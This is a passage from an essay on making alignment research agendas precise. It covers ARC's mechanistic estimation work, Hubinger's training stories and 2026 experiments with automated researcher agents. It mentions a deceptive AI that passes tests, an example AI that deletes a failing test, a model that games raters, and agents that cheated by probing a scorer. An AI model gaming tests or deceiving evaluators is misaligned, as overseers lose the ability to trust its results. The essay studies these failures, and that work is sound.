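ARC calls the second method mechanistic because it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This matters for alignment because a deceptive AI would behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. The mechanistic estimate can still be badly wrong if its assumptions are false. ARC is betting that every such error has a structural reason that somebody could find and feed back into the method.

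ARC now has an algorithm of this kind that beats sampling on a simple type of network, and its researchers can give similar problems to academics who know other types. In 2024 the agenda was too vague for a member of staff to write down, but by 2026 people outside ARC could work on parts of it.

In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher revisited his objections and described the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". In 2025, ARC was willing to accept some facts about a network's own reasoning without explanation, such as a chess program's valuation of a queen at nine pawns. ARC now says it must explain everything a network computes and may leave only facts about the outside data unexplained. For example, it should be able to calculate how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. If it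 can't, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

The new version is a good repair by Lakatos's standard because it claims more than the old one and could fail sooner. Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success in time to matter. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

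Large parts of the agenda are still vague. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice for the method. Its writer can't explain how detecting unusual causes of behaviour would work, and doesn't think any colleague could. He considers the question of what an AI should be aligned to the most neglected part of the agenda. This fits the worry that a demand for exactness draws people towards what is easy to formalise. Matolcsi had a similar fear when ARC began to study small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. That task involves no facts about the outside world, so it avoids the question he thought most likely to make the agenda fail.

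ARC's experience partly justifies its early vagueness. The matching sampling principle grew out of older, looser ideas about estimation, which might have been abandoned if every agenda had to be exact from the start. But progress sped up only when ARC chose a narrower goal, which suggests that it could have gained by looking for one earlier. This is also a single case in which vague ideas led to something, and agendas that people abandon while they are still vague leave less of a record.

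Outside criticism helped even while the agenda was vague. When Matolcsi's post appeared, another ARC researcher at first replied that ARC could aim for a more limited goal. After Matolcsi pressed him on empirical regularities, the researcher agreed that no realistic use of the work could avoid them and decided that ARC should study them in parallel. The vagueness also did little harm in the meantime, since no company was training AI systems based on ARC's agenda.

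### Training stories

In his 2021 post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, Evan Hubinger, who also wrote the overview of 11 proposals, suggested a level of detail between a hunch and a program. He asks proposers for a training story, an account of what kind of model they want, why that model would be good, and why training would produce it. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* describes these stories as a way to flesh out and evaluate proposals.

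In the example of the AI that deleted a failing test from a billing program, suppose the proposer now plans to show raters a full record of the AI's work.

| Question | The proposer's story | A possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| What model do the developers want? | One that works out what the program should do, changes it until it does that, and lists every change | The story leaves out what the model does when it can't fix the program |
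| Why would it be good? | A person who reads the list can undo any bad change | The changes may be too many or too subtle for anyone to check |
| Why would training produce it? | Raters reward honest records, and the model starts out imitating programmers, who usually fix the bug | A model that predicts what raters will check could score just as well |

The first answer has to describe how the model makes its decisions, because "a model that does what we intend" would fit any scheme and give a critic nothing to examine.

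Hubinger divides the last answer into constraints and nudges. A constraint is a condition that any model must meet to come through training, in this case getting high ratings. A nudge only makes some of those models more likely than others. The model that predicts what raters will check also gets high ratings, so the proposer's case depends on the nudge, which is the early imitation of programmers. Both sides can now see that they disagree about how much that imitation matters, and could design an experiment to find out.

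The training story doesn't specify the network's size or the training algorithm, so it could still hold if both changed. Unlike training code, it also describes the intended model. In the SmartVault game, the builder gives the core of a training story when describing the direct translator, and the breaker responds with a different model that would pass the same training.

Anyone can write a training story for someone else's scheme, so the story may be a straw man. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* does this for several proposals, and its writer warns that the proposers haven't endorsed the results and that his own understanding is shallow. He also uses "contribution stories", which describe how a piece of research would contribute to safe AI. ARC's agenda needs something like this because it isn't yet a scheme for training anything.

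### What detail costs in 2026

A researcher with a loose idea could once say that coding and testing it would take months. AI agents now do some of this work for a few dollars an hour.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The setting stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in five days. They cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour.

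The agents did best when each started from a different, vague research direction and chose the details along the way. In preliminary trials, a list of specific ideas written in advance gave much worse results, because the ideas clustered around a few approaches and many that sounded principled didn't work. This supports the view that people can fix details too early. But each idea stayed vague only until an agent wrote a program for it, and the researchers could then publish the best methods as pseudocode.

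Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to testing what happens when someone else develops a sketch. They paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose 30 ways of training small models out of faults such as deception and flattery. In one set of runs, they gave agents one of these ideas and told them to implement it faithfully, fill in any unspecified details, and then improve on it.

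For deception, the best human idea was to train a model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure. The proposal gave starting values for settings such as the learning rate, which others were meant to tune. The agents' own best idea used the same principle. They added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model had to respond to the statement's truth and not to the pressure.

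A human researcher cost $150 an hour, so an eight-hour proposal cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a team of five working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers used to train the models. The team would try many methods in that time.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the human researchers tackled. The comparison favors the agents, because only the agents could keep revising their methods. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

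The experiment also required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before training a model. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to reproduce it. Any journal or funder could adopt the same rule, and checking for missing details now also takes little effort.

A critic could also give the same sketch to several agents and see how they fill the gaps, which would help settle what the obvious version of a scheme is. Agents may be less useful for finding an unusual version that works. In the experiments on flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which also dominated the published research. When five agents began with five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), the extra variety disappeared within about 20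 methods.

A method that is easy to implement may not carry over to larger systems or measure the right thing. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model and got an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Their agents also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. Chen and colleagues had more success in an early test with a capable model. An agent created training data for an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

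People still seem to matter most in deciding what to aim for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are pivotal when agents create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas. The finding that human ideas gave the agents no advantage is consistent with this, because people had already chosen the benchmarks in that experiment.

The effort required is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a scheme vague when someone could build it on a small model and score the result. A proposer who claims that a particular form of approval training prevents flattery can have an agent build several versions within days. Vagueness is still excusable for parts nobody knows how to build or measure. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already cover, and contrasted them with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where people can't easily tell whether a method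 has worked. An agent could probably write the code for a SmartVault reporter, but developers would have no way to score the reporter's answers about things people can't see.
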